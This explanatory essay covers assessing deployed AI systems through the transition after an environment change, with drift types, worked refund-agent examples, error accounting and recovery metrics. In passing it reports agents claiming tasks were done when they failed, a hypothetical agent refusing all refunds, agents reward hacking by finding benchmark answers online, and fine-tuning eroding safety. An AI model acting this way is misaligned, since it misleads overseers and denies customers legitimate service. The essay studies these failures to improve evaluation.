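# Assessing a deployed AI system while it adjusts to a changed environment

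## What happens between a change and settled behaviour

A deployed AI system is a trained model in daily use, together with the software, data and people around it. Its developers test it before release, but conditions change afterwards. An environment change is any change in the system's inputs, correct answers, tools, rules or users. For example, customers ask about new products, a supplier rewrites an interface, or a regulator changes a rule. The transition is the period after such a change, when the system may do worse, adjust or carry on as before, until its behaviour settles. Behaviour has settled when it no longer changes systematically while the environment stays fixed, though some systems never reach this point.

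Testing a system before a change and again once it has settled can miss poor performance in between. For models that keep learning while in use, Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) point out in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that a score from one moment does not guarantee performance the moment before or after it.

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent made up of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The agent issues refunds through a tool that takes an amount in euros. One night the payments team changes the tool to take cents instead. When a customer then asks for 40 euros back, the agent still enters the amount in euros, as 40. The tool accepts the call, and the customer receives 40 cents and a message that the refund is complete.

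### Kinds of environment change

Researchers who study data streams describe an environment by a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. Haug and colleagues call a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, virtual drift. This happens if the shop starts selling in Portugal and messages arrive in Portuguese, but the refund policy stays the same. They call a change in P(Y | X) real drift, which means the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a message that earned a refund last week should now get a refusal.

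The two kinds of drift call for different evidence. Anyone watching the incoming messages will see the Portuguese. Noticing that old answers have become wrong usually requires labelled data, meaning inputs paired with their current correct answers, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Both kinds of drift can also happen at the same time.

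A changed tool or rule is technically a case of real drift, since the right action for the same request is now different. For agents it helps to treat it separately, because an agent can inspect its tools and an outdated action can go through without any error. To study this, Xu, Yin and colleagues built small calendar, task-list and mail services (*Experience Rot*, 2026). Some of their changes rename a field, which the tool's definition shows. Others reverse the meaning of a number without changing its range or the tool's definition. They found opposite conventions of this kind in real software. Across Todoist's own interface and two connectors for it, task priority 1 is the highest in some places and 4 is the highest in others.

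*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts such events more finely. Changes can affect the rules, where things are stored, who has permission to act, what stock or time slots are available, and which sequence of tools completes a job. Some events combine several of these. Users also change what they want, sometimes halfway through a request. When a user replaced one value with another in the function-calling tasks of *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a common failure was to put the new value into the wrong argument of the call.

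Changes of the same kind can differ in timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* gives each drift a starting point d_s, an end point d_e and a width w = d_e − d_s. An abrupt change has width zero, like the overnight switch to cents. In a gradual change, the old and new conditions coexist until the new ones take over, as when the payments team moves one country at a time to the new tool. In an incremental change, a single condition shifts continuously, with no clear before and after. A recurring change brings back an earlier condition, as December brings back Christmas shoppers.

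Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, reduce these patterns to two for their mathematical analysis. Either the average payoff of an action stays constant except at isolated moments, or it changes by at most a small amount b at each step. This reduction is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish recurring changes, which matter for a deployed system because it does better when old conditions return if it has kept its old knowledge.

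Slow changes are harder to measure than an overnight switch, which has a clear start time to count from. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warns that at the start of a gradual change, a case from the new source is easy to mistake for noise. The environment's own transition ends at d_e, but the system's transition can continue well past that point. If an incremental change never stops, the system's behaviour may never settle.

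### What can adapt

Adaptation is any change in the system in response to the new environment. It can happen in several places, at a different speed in each.

The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, are usually the slowest part of the system to change. The operator gathers new data and retrains the model, and the old version serves customers until the new one replaces it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), lists catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages the model's performance on old ones, among the risks of retraining.

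In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts while it works, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals by a mean and a spread measured on the training data. When the camera or the weather changes, those stored statistics no longer fit the inputs. The simplest remedy in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) recomputes the statistics from each incoming batch and leaves the weights unchanged. Other methods also update some or all of the weights, without knowing which predictions were right.

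A language-model agent can adapt without any change to its weights. Its context, the text of the current session, accumulates error messages, tool results and corrections from the user, and its next action depends on them. This adaptation is quick and normally ends with the session. Memory files and stored skills (saved procedures for doing a task) last longer, so a lesson saved on Monday is still available on Friday, even if it stopped being true on Wednesday.

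In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents with experience of a different version of a service did much worse than agents with no experience. Six models, all with fixed weights, carried out a task in one version of the service and then a similar task, in some runs after the service had changed without notice. The documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning. Agents with no earlier task succeeded in 63% of runs, partly because their default guess happened to match the running version. Agents whose earlier task used the current version succeeded every time, while those whose earlier task used the other version succeeded in 23% of runs. Even with fuller documentation, when the definition in front of them listed the new field, this last group succeeded in only 49% of runs.

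Experience from before a change does not always hurt. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where some commands stop working partway through, persistent memory cut one model's calls to those commands from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, though it raised another's from 2.38 to 2.76. The results of Xu and colleagues are much worse. This may be because a model can notice when a command stops working, but gets no such sign from a tool that accepts the old call and does the wrong thing.

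An AI system's stored knowledge also lags behind changes in its environment. Huang and colleagues let 20 models keep memory and skills across a series of tasks and inspected what each had saved. After the first task that a change affected, the best model had correctly recorded under 38% of the facts it needed to update.

Finally, some systems don't adapt until an operator steps in. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared one week of alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with one week three weeks after it. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained,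 and the hospital switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The transition includes those weeks and whatever followed the switch-off, just as it would include any retraining. Wong and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the alerts. The remaining patients were sicker than usual, so the extra alerts may well have been correct, but there were more than the staff could use.

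### The transition curve

A plot of performance against time, with the change at zero, shows the transition as a curve with recognisable parts. Suppose the refund agent normally gets 95 refunds in 100 right, which is the level before the change. On the first morning with the new tool it gets 30 in 100 right, and this fall is the drop. Most of the 30 come from sessions where no old note about refunds came up and the agent read the current documentation.

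Then, for two days, nothing improves. The tool returns no errors, the agent reports every refund as done, and customers have not yet looked at their bank statements. This is the delay before any response, and it lasts until evidence of the failure reaches something that can act on it. On the third day complaints come in. The agent checks some of the refunds, finds the mistake and saves a new note, and the score climbs over the next few days. It levels off at 88, the settled level, because a few old notes are still in memory and the agent occasionally retrieves them.

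Two tests, one before the change and one after the curve had flattened, would show a loss of seven points but miss the errors made in between. At 200 refunds a day, the agent issued 260 more wrong refunds than usual during the two days of delay alone. Recovery time depends on the target. The agent was back at 85 within the week but never returned to 95.

The numbers in that example are invented, but *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports measured curves of this sort. Agents handle a series of cases, choosing one of four actions each time, under a rule they have to work out by trying cases of their own. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one that used to matter, and another factor's effect reverses. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, six of the eight models lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after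 the change. They then partly recovered, but over the last two batches all six were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their own earlier level.

The episodes stopped there, so whether a longer run would have closed the gap is unknown. There is some reason to doubt it, since agents gave the same account of the rule before and after it changed in 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible. The two remaining models lost very little, but only because they had been choosing almost at random from the start, so their small drop is not reassuring.

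### Curves that do not come back

Sometimes an agent's performance drops after a change and does not recover. Xu and colleagues found that, when the documentation was complete, an agent with outdated experience told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. An agent that mistakes every failure for a success has no reason to start correcting its behaviour. However, they tested only one task after each change, so they measured how far performance dropped but not how long it stayed low.

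Other systems recover and then collapse. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that learn during use from labels supplied by a slowly updated copy of themselves. Without adaptation, their model classified 18.0% of a standard set of corrupted images correctly. With one form of adaptation it averaged 27.3%, and anyone who stopped testing there would have concluded that the adaptation worked. When they repeated the same sequence 20 times, the average was 7.9%, far worse than without adaptation. The model's wrong guesses had affected the copy's updates, and the copy then supplied worse labels.

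A model that keeps adapting can eventually assign every input to a handful of classes. Operators can reset it to its original weights, but Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, show that a full reset also discards what the model had usefully learned. Accuracy falls at each reset and takes time to recover, so each reset starts a new transition.

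Adapting models do not always collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports no sustained decline in three methods over 256 batches of changing image corruptions. One method did slightly better on a type of noise when it recurred, scoring 76.37% against 74.37% earlier. Whether a model collapses depends on the method and probably also on the length of the run, since Sójka and colleagues' classifiers began to decline only after the second or third pass through the sequence.

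A system can also recover on the new task but lose the ability to do an old one. Huang and colleagues give the example of a delivery directory that moves while the delivery policy stays the same. An agent may find the new directory, rewrite its saved note and lose policy details that are still valid. It still scores perfectly on the current task, so the loss appears only when a later task needs the policy. Retrained networks can also get sharply worse at old tasks within the first steps of training, then partly recover. Researchers call this the stability gap.

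### Drift, adaptation and forgetting

Four things in this account are easy to confuse because published work calls most of them "drift". Data drift is change over time in the data a system receives or in the correct answers for that data, and it happens outside the system. Behavioural drift is change over time in what the system does, whether or not its environment has changed. The sepsis model's doubled alert rate is behavioural drift, even if every alert was correct.

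Adaptation is a response to the environment, whether or not the response is good. A refund agent that reacts to complaints by refusing all refunds has adapted. Forgetting is the loss of performance on something the system could do before and that is still wanted. Once the payments tool takes amounts in cents instead of euros, an agent that has stopped entering euros has not forgotten anything in this sense. The loss would count as forgetting if the payments team went back to the old version.

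The literature uses "drift" and "shift" inconsistently. According to the tables in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), some researchers use "concept shift" for a change in the correct answers and others for any sudden change. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) defines data drift under the heading "Behavioral Drift". In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), data drift means that an agent reads more data than its task permits, not that the data has changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) adds memory drift, for stored knowledge that gradually becomes less accurate. Readers therefore have to check what each paper describes as changing, and what it is compared with.

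Behaviour can drift even when the environment hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studies shifts in models' tendencies caused by fine-tuning, and notes that providers also update models without changing their names. A shop whose tools, rules and customers have stayed the same could mistake the effects of such an update for a failure to adapt. Answers to the same prompt also vary when the model is unchanged, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation drift. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which a single version's answers differed in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when they asked again. A dip of that size after a tool change may be unrelated to the tool.

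## Deciding whether a check of settled behaviour is enough

The simplest way to test a system that faces a change is to measure it beforehand, wait until its behaviour has settled, and measure it again. This method can miss problems, as the refund agent showed, but it has considerable advantages and is enough for some systems.

### The case for testing only settled behaviour

The clearest argument for checking only settled behaviour is that it costs less. While behaviour stays fixed, a tester can send as many test requests as the budget allows, on any day, and average the results. A transition happens only once per change, so to observe it again the tester has to restore the system's earlier weights, memory and saved skills and replay the change.

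Measurements of settled behaviour are also less noisy. If a system gets 1% of requests wrong, a test of 1,000 requests will find about 10 errors, give or take 3. If the tester instead spreads those requests over ten points of a transition curve, each point gets only 100. Near the settled end of the curve, the tester would expect about one error per point and would learn little from seeing none or three.

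Two teams can compare settled error rates fairly directly, but to compare transitions they must first agree on when the change began, how often to measure and what counts as recovered. Even then, a fall in accuracy over time does not show whether the model is failing to adapt or the new data is simply harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out this problem in *Tracking Adaptation Time* and propose three measures to tell the two apart.

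Software engineers have long relied on settled behaviour when measuring speed. Some programs run on a virtual machine, which compiles the busiest parts of a program while it runs, so early runs are slow and erratic. Testers almost always discard this warm-up and report the speed that follows. But in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, Barrett and Bolz-Tereick (2016) tested whether small, widely studied programs ever reach a steady speed under tightly controlled conditions. At most 43.5% of the pairings of virtual machine and program consistently reached a steady state of peak performance. *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software* (2022) adds that developers often misjudge, by a wide margin, when warm-up ends. AI systems may settle more or less reliably than these programs, but a tester who relies on settled behaviour still has to show that the system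 has settled, which takes several measurements over time.

A model with fixed weights, no memory and no session history cannot adapt. Its performance after an abrupt change will not improve with time, so one test under the new conditions is enough until an operator intervenes.

A check of settled behaviour may not be enough for a system that carries anything over from one moment to the next, because starting it afresh in the new environment skips the change itself. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, includes both static shifts, which alter the conditions before a run and then hold them fixed, and runtime interventions, which alter them during the run. A robot arm might cope with a cup in an unfamiliar place and still fail when someone moves the cup halfway through the reach.

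If a system does adapt, testing only its settled behaviour is reasonable when its transitions are short, rare and reversible. An operator can check each of these conditions.

### How many errors fall in the transition

Suppose a system handles 10,000 requests a day, spread evenly, and gets 1% of them wrong when settled. Its environment changes once a week, and for six hours afterwards it gets 20% wrong. Those six hours are 3.6% of the week and contain 2,500 requests, so they produce 500 errors. The other 67,500 requests produce 675. The week's total is 1,175 errors, and 43% of them come from the transition. A tester who knew only the settled rate would have predicted 700.

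If a fraction p of requests arrive while the system is in transition, and its error rate is e_t during transition and e_s when settled, its overall error rate is e_s + p(e_t − e_s). This rate depends heavily on how often the environment changes. The table keeps the six hours and both error rates, and assumes that each change starts a new transition.

| Time between changes | Share of time in transition | Overall error rate | Share of errors in transition |
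|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.07% | 1.01% | 1.4% |
| Four weeks | 0.9% | 1.17% | 15% |
| One week | 3.6% | 1.68% | 43% |
| One day | 25% | 5.75% | 87% |
| Six hours | 100% | 20% | 100% |

With yearly changes, the settled error rate is an excellent summary. With daily changes it is off by a factor of almost six.

When training improves only a system's settled behaviour, a test of that behaviour becomes less adequate because it misses a larger share of the errors. If better training cuts the settled error rate from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the transition as it was, the weekly total falls to about 568 errors, and 88% of them come from the six-hour transition that the test doesn't cover.

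Given this calculation, an operator can also reduce exposure without new testing, either by scheduling a change for the quietest hours of the night or by taking the system out of service until it has settled. Taking it out of service works for a model that engineers retrain offline, but not for the refund agent, which needs complaints from real customers to detect a problem.

The difficult term in the formula is e_t, because tests of settled behaviour don't measure it. Using a figure from a different change is risky. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three algorithms that learn by trial and reward in small grid worlds, changing one part of the environment at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part changed, and none was best throughout. They also report the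 immediate effect of a change separately from the later adaptation, since a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

The size of the first drop also does not show how long a transition will last. Huang and colleagues found that agents had similar drops after two kinds of change, but by the fourth affected task they had almost fully recovered from one and were still nearly nine points down after the other.

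### When changes arrive as fast as recovery

In the last row of the table, the system never settles, so its 1% error rate describes a state it does not reach in service. But a tester could produce that state in the laboratory by holding the environment fixed for long enough.

*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes environment tempo, which is how fast the environment changes, from agent tempo, which is how often the agent updates its policy (the rule by which it picks actions). An agent that updates often may still recover slowly, so an operator should compare the time between changes with the recovery time itself. For models that adapt on unlabelled inputs, *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that the total time spent recovering is at most the recovery time multiplied by one more than the number of changes.

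Changes from different sources add up, even when no single team would see a reason for concern in its own release calendar. If the teams in charge of payments, stock, delivery and returns each make one change a week, and the transitions don't overlap, the system in the example spends 14% of its time in transition and makes 2,600 errors a week.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that forecasts how much adaptation a coming change will demand and compares this with what the learner can safely manage. If the demand is too great, the method narrows the set of permitted actions in advance. In a driving environment whose conditions changed, it reduced safety violations mainly in short windows around the changes. Averages over long settled stretches would have shown little of that benefit.

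### Acts that nobody can undo

Counting errors gives them all the same weight, which is fair only if someone can correct them afterwards. When the refund agent sends 40 cents instead of 40 euros, the shop can pay the rest and apologise. If the unit had changed from cents to euros instead, the agent would have sent the customer 4,000 euros, and the shop would have had to ask for the money back.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and its effects on the world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting the text off at an earlier point, but can only partly roll back the effects on the world. The paper sorts actions by how reversible they are, from those that leave the world unchanged, such as looking up an order, to those that nobody can reverse, or only at a prohibitive cost.

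An agent can therefore recover even if its surroundings do not. An experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) illustrates this, although it involved no environment change. Agents received cancellation requests that matched more than one item. In 63% of the runs in which one model, Qwen3.5-27B, went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation had already gone through. A check of what the agent knew at the end would have found the right information.

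A short or rare transition is much less reassuring for actions like these. A yearly change accounts for only 1.4% of errors in the table, but that is still 500 errors, and one of them may be the deletion of a customer's only copy of something. An operator can remove this worry by requiring a person to approve irreversible actions until the system has settled, but this delays those actions.

### Where a system settles can depend on the path

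A system's actions during the transition also shape what it learns. Suppose two copies of the refund agent go through the switch to cents on the same night. The first copy receives a complaint about a refund of 40 cents, so it checks the tool's documentation and saves a note about units. The second first hears from an accountant puzzled by odd amounts, and it saves a note to pass every refund to staff. It then makes no refund calls, so it never receives the evidence that would correct the note. Both copies settle within the week, but only the first does its job.

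The same system, facing the same change, can settle into different behaviour depending on what happens while it adjusts. This is called path dependence. Suppose one copy settles into good behaviour and a second into poor behaviour. Testing the second copy after it settles would reveal the poor behaviour but not its cause, and testing only the first would give no warning about the second. Where path dependence is plausible, one successful trial before release is therefore weak evidence of how the deployed copy will behave, and the tester needs several runs with the early events in different orders.

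The same feedback occurred in a real case, where early mistakes by Sójka and colleagues' image classifiers spoiled the labels the classifiers learned from later.

### Eventual stability does not limit the path

Sometimes an operator has good grounds to expect recovery, such as a training procedure that is known to converge. Those grounds don't rule out something very bad happening before the system recovers, as a small example from the theory of dynamical systems shows.

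Let x₁ and x₂ measure how far a system is from its resting state, where both are zero. They change over time as follows:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 20x₂

dx₂/dt = −2x₂

In matrix form this is dx/dt = Ax with A = [[−1, 20], [0, −2]], written row by row. Each quantity shrinks on its own, but x₂ also feeds into x₁. The eigenvalues of A are the long-run growth rates of the system's basic patterns of motion. Here they are −1 and −2, both negative, so every disturbance eventually dies away.

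If the system starts at (0, 1), with x₁ at rest and x₂ disturbed by one unit, the solution is x₂ = e^(−2t) and x₁ = 20(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). x₁ rises until e^(−t) = 2e^(−2t), at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where it equals 20(1/2 − 1/4) = 5, five times the original disturbance. It does not fall back below 1 until t is about 2.9. A tester who looked only at t = 10 would find x₁ under 0.001.

Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, analyse the same system with any positive number α in place of the 20. The peak is α/4 and always occurs at t = ln 2, while the eigenvalues stay at −1 and −2 for every α. The excursion can therefore be arbitrarily large without any change in the long-run decay rates.

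The growth occurs because the two patterns point in nearly the same direction. One lies along (20, 0) and the other along (20, −1), less than three degrees apart. The starting point (0, 1) is the first vector minus the second, so their large first components initially cancel. The second vector shrinks twice as fast, so these components stop cancelling and x₁ moves away from zero.

A matrix A is non-normal when AAᵀ differs from AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are generally not at right angles. A related quantity, reactivity, is the highest initial growth rate of any disturbance, relative to its size. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (Poggialini, Di Santo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the matrix, (A + Aᵀ)/2. If reactivity is positive, some disturbances grow before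 they decay. Here the symmetric part is [[−1, 10], [10, −2]], with eigenvalues −1.5 ± √100.25, so the reactivity is about 8.5.

Reactivity describes the worst starting direction. From (0, 1), the overall distance from rest shrinks for the first 0.005 units of time before growing. A stable system must be non-normal to be reactive, but not all stable non-normal systems are reactive. Replacing 20 with 2 leaves the matrix non-normal, but its reactivity is about −0.4, so every disturbance shrinks from the start.

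This is an existence proof about dynamical systems, showing that eventual recovery does not by itself limit what happens first. It is not evidence that a given AI system behaves this way, and we have no matrix A for a refund agent with old notes in its memory. The effect is common in physics. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (Fruchart and Vitelli, 2026) reviews systems whose parts act on each other unequally and describes such amplification as generic among them. In the neural model that Poggialini and colleagues study, random fluctuations can push the system out of a stable active state and trap it near an inactive one.

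The nearest result in machine learning concerns the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Accelerated methods keep some momentum from earlier steps to converge faster. Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021), in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*, prove that two such methods can first move away from the best solution. For quadratic problems, the worst-case peak in the error grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. With a condition number of 1,000, their bounds for one of the two, Polyak's heavy-ball method, place this peak at about step 16, with an error 7 to 9 times the initial one. Plain gradient descent, with a suitable step size, moves steadily closer to the solution. Neural networks are not quadratic problems, so even this result shows only that a temporary setback during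 retraining is plausible.

### The argument that final scores hide the process

Jiang and colleagues make the general argument for watching how agents adapt in section 7.3 of their survey, first posted in December 2025. They write that most evaluations of adapted agents report only a final figure, such as a success rate. They argue that this hides instability, drift in how an agent uses its tools, and reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Methods with the same final score can differ sharply in how stable and safe they were during adaptation.

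The argument is logically sound, since different performance curves can end at the same level, but the survey's illustrations are weaker. One compares Search-R1 and s3, two systems that answer questions by search, which reach similar accuracy after about 170,000 and 2,400 training examples respectively. Those totals show the difference without a curve. The survey also notes that the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the systems differ in several ways. Another illustration is that a system can do well on one metric and poorly on another, but this is a problem of choosing metrics and would exist even if nothing changed.

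Jiang and colleagues also suggest tracking entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices, as a sign of whether adaptation is healthy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. However, entropy collapse was associated with poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well.

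The most important example would be a temporary loss of safety in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but the developers' paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), does not show one. According to the survey, reinforcement learning eroded the model's guardrails before they partly returned, so a final safety test would have missed a period of vulnerability. The paper compares successive versions on about twenty benchmarks, none of which measures safety, and of those versions its safety report tests only the finished one. Scores did dip temporarily on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where one intermediate version scored 91.9%, the next 86.4% and the finished model 91.8%. However, these were versions in development rather than a single system in service.

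The survey's real example of reward hacking is agents that searched the web for a benchmark's answers, which evaluators discovered by reading logs. But this example shows that a score can conceal how an agent works at any time, including after the agent has settled. The chapter on evaluation gives no measured case of tool-use drift. Jiang and colleagues say that they know of no systematic measurement of stability when an agent and its tools adapt together, and that their proposed metrics still need testing.

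Studies of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, provide better measurements. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that task accuracy generally kept rising with longer training while safety fell. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a harmful dataset, the success rate of attacks against it rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through the data. Safety declined less with training on maths and code. A task score alone would not show this loss, but a final test that included safety would detect it.

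Measurements taken during retraining show when to stop, which a final test cannot do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Checks every five steps showed that, on average, 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment appeared. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Frequent checks during retraining also reveal the stability gap.

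The curves that Wang and colleagues measured are still the more direct evidence for agents that adapt in service. They show that a transition can matter, but not how often it does in deployed systems. An operator has to determine that for each system and each kind of change.

### A decision rule

Testing only settled behaviour is enough if all of these hold for the kind of change in question:

1. Repeated measurements show that the system settles, and that it does so well before the next change from any source.
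2. The extra errors are acceptable. Their number is the number of changes, times the requests in each transition, times the difference between the transition and settled error rates.
3. The system cannot take irreversible actions during the transition, or a person approves each one.
4. Several runs through the same change settle at about the same level.

If any of these conditions fails, or nobody knows whether it holds, the operator should test the transition. An operator who has no error rate for the transition can assume that every request fails during it. In the worked example, a shop willing to accept 70 extra errors a week could then skip the transition test only if it was sure that the system settles within about ten minutes. If a trial run had shown an error rate of 20%, the limit would be about 53 minutes, far less than the six hours the system needs.

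## Choosing measures of the drop, the recovery and the total loss

Testing a system through a transition produces a curve of scores over time, which has to be reduced to a few numbers before two systems can be compared. Researchers have proposed measures of how far performance falls, how long it takes to recover and how much the system loses in total. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measure can decide which system looks better.

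Take two invented systems, A and B. Both scored 90 out of 100 before an abrupt change, and these are their scores in the ten periods after it:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 88 | 90 |

A and B both end at 90, so a test of settled behaviour would not distinguish them. Their averages over the ten periods are also nearly equal, at 83.8 for A and 84.2 for B. But A falls to 50 and is almost back to normal by period 3, while B never falls below 80 and takes all ten periods to return to 90.

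*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar illustration with three hypothetical agents. As conditions get steadily worse, the first agent's reward never declines, the second's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest. All three look equal when averaged over the whole test, at 10 per episode, but the third is the worst choice for anyone who plans to keep using it.

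### Drop and recovery in data streams

To tell poor adaptation from a harder task, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, run the same learning algorithm on three streams of data. Stream S_A contains only the old conditions and stream S_B only the new ones. The third stream, S_C, moves from old to new. At time t, each of its examples comes from S_A with probability λ(t) and otherwise from S_B, where

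λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀)/w)).

Here t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w sets its length. Accuracy on S_B shows what the algorithm can achieve under the new conditions if it has never been exposed to the old ones, so it is a fair target for recovery.

*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak, 2021) measures the duration of recovery as (t₂ − t₁)/T, where T is the length of the whole stream. The interval starts at t₁, when accuracy on S_C falls below 95% of accuracy on S_A, and ends at t₂, when it climbs back to 95% of accuracy on S_B. The paper calls this interval the restoration time.

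The second measure, maximum performance loss, is the largest relative shortfall at any moment:

maximum over t of (S(t) − S_C(t)) / S(t),

where S_C(t) is now the accuracy on the changing stream and S(t) is the lower of the accuracies on the other two. Worst-case accuracy, a measure for models that keep training, also records a low point.

Suppose that A and B would each score 90 on either unmixed stream. The threshold is then 95% of 90, or 85.5. Both systems fall below it in period 1. A is back above it in period 3 and B in period 7, so restoration takes two periods for A and six for B. The maximum loss is 40/90, or 44%, for A and 10/90, or 11%, for B. If the stream has ten periods on each side of the change, T is 20 and the durations are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Doubling the length of the stream would halve both durations even if the systems recovered no faster, so durations from streams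 of different lengths are comparable only after the tester multiplies each by its stream's T.

The two measures also gave different results in Shaker and Hüllermeier's experiments. In one, the algorithms learned to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and then the labels were swapped. A decision tree and an algorithm that stores past examples both recovered quickly and fully, but the tree's accuracy fell drastically first. This is probably because the tree had to replace whole branches, whereas the other algorithm could simply delete outdated examples.

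Haug and colleagues measure from the change itself, which happens at a known time t_d. Their drift performance deterioration is the mean error over the W steps from t_d onwards, minus the mean error over the W steps before it. The result depends heavily on W. With a window of one period, A deteriorates by 40 points and B by 10. With three periods the figures are 20.7 and 9.3, and with ten they are 6.2 and 5.8. The measure captures the initial drop when the window is short and comes close to the average loss when it is long.

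The drift restoration time is t_res − t_d, where t_res is the first step at which the error is no higher than its mean before the change. This is stricter than a 95% threshold, and gives three periods for A and nine for B. Both measures require the tester to know when the change happened, which few real datasets record. One exception is a dataset of sensor readings of flying insects, from an experiment in which researchers altered the temperature and humidity.

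Kozal and colleagues had no unmixed streams to compare with, so they took the target from the system's own later results. To calculate their Sample Restoration, SR(p), they find the lowest accuracy after the change and then the highest accuracy from that point on. SR(p) is the number of examples the system receives until it first reaches a share p of that highest accuracy. At 100 examples a period and p = 0.95, A needs 300 examples and B needs 700.

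Measuring recovery in examples instead of updates can change how settings compare. When Kozal and colleagues trained a model on data in chunks of different sizes, it recovered after roughly the same number of chunks each time, so more examples arrived before recovery when the chunks were larger. This difference can matter to an operator because those examples may be customers.

Sample Restoration takes its target from the system's own later results, so a system that never recovers can still count as restored. If accuracy falls from 90 to 50 and stays there, the highest later accuracy is 50, and the system counts as restored in the first chunk. Any report of Sample Restoration therefore needs to include the settled score.

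### Measures for agents that learn from reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, use similar measures under other names. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, built small grid worlds whose rules change partway through training. In one, the agent needs a key to open a door, and after the change a different key opens it. They record four numbers:

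- Resilience is the trained agent's score in the changed world before it adapts, minus the score of an agent that acts at random there.
- One-shot adaptive performance is the agent's score after a single episode in the changed world.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions the agent needs before its performance converges, so a lower figure is better.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which it converges, measured above the random agent's score.

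One agent trained on the door task for 500,000 steps before the change, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Its resilience was 0.0531. Its score reached 0.22 after one episode and converged at 0.8 after about 300,000 steps. These are also the agent's actual scores, because random agents always scored zero on this task. Reporting only adaptive efficiency would have hidden the fourfold improvement after one episode.

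Balloch's later thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), keeps the name resilience but defines it differently. Let P_old be the agent's best score before the change, P_new its score in the changed world before adapting, and P_random the random agent's score in that world. The two definitions are:

resilience (2022) = P_new − P_random

resilience (2024) = P_old − P_new

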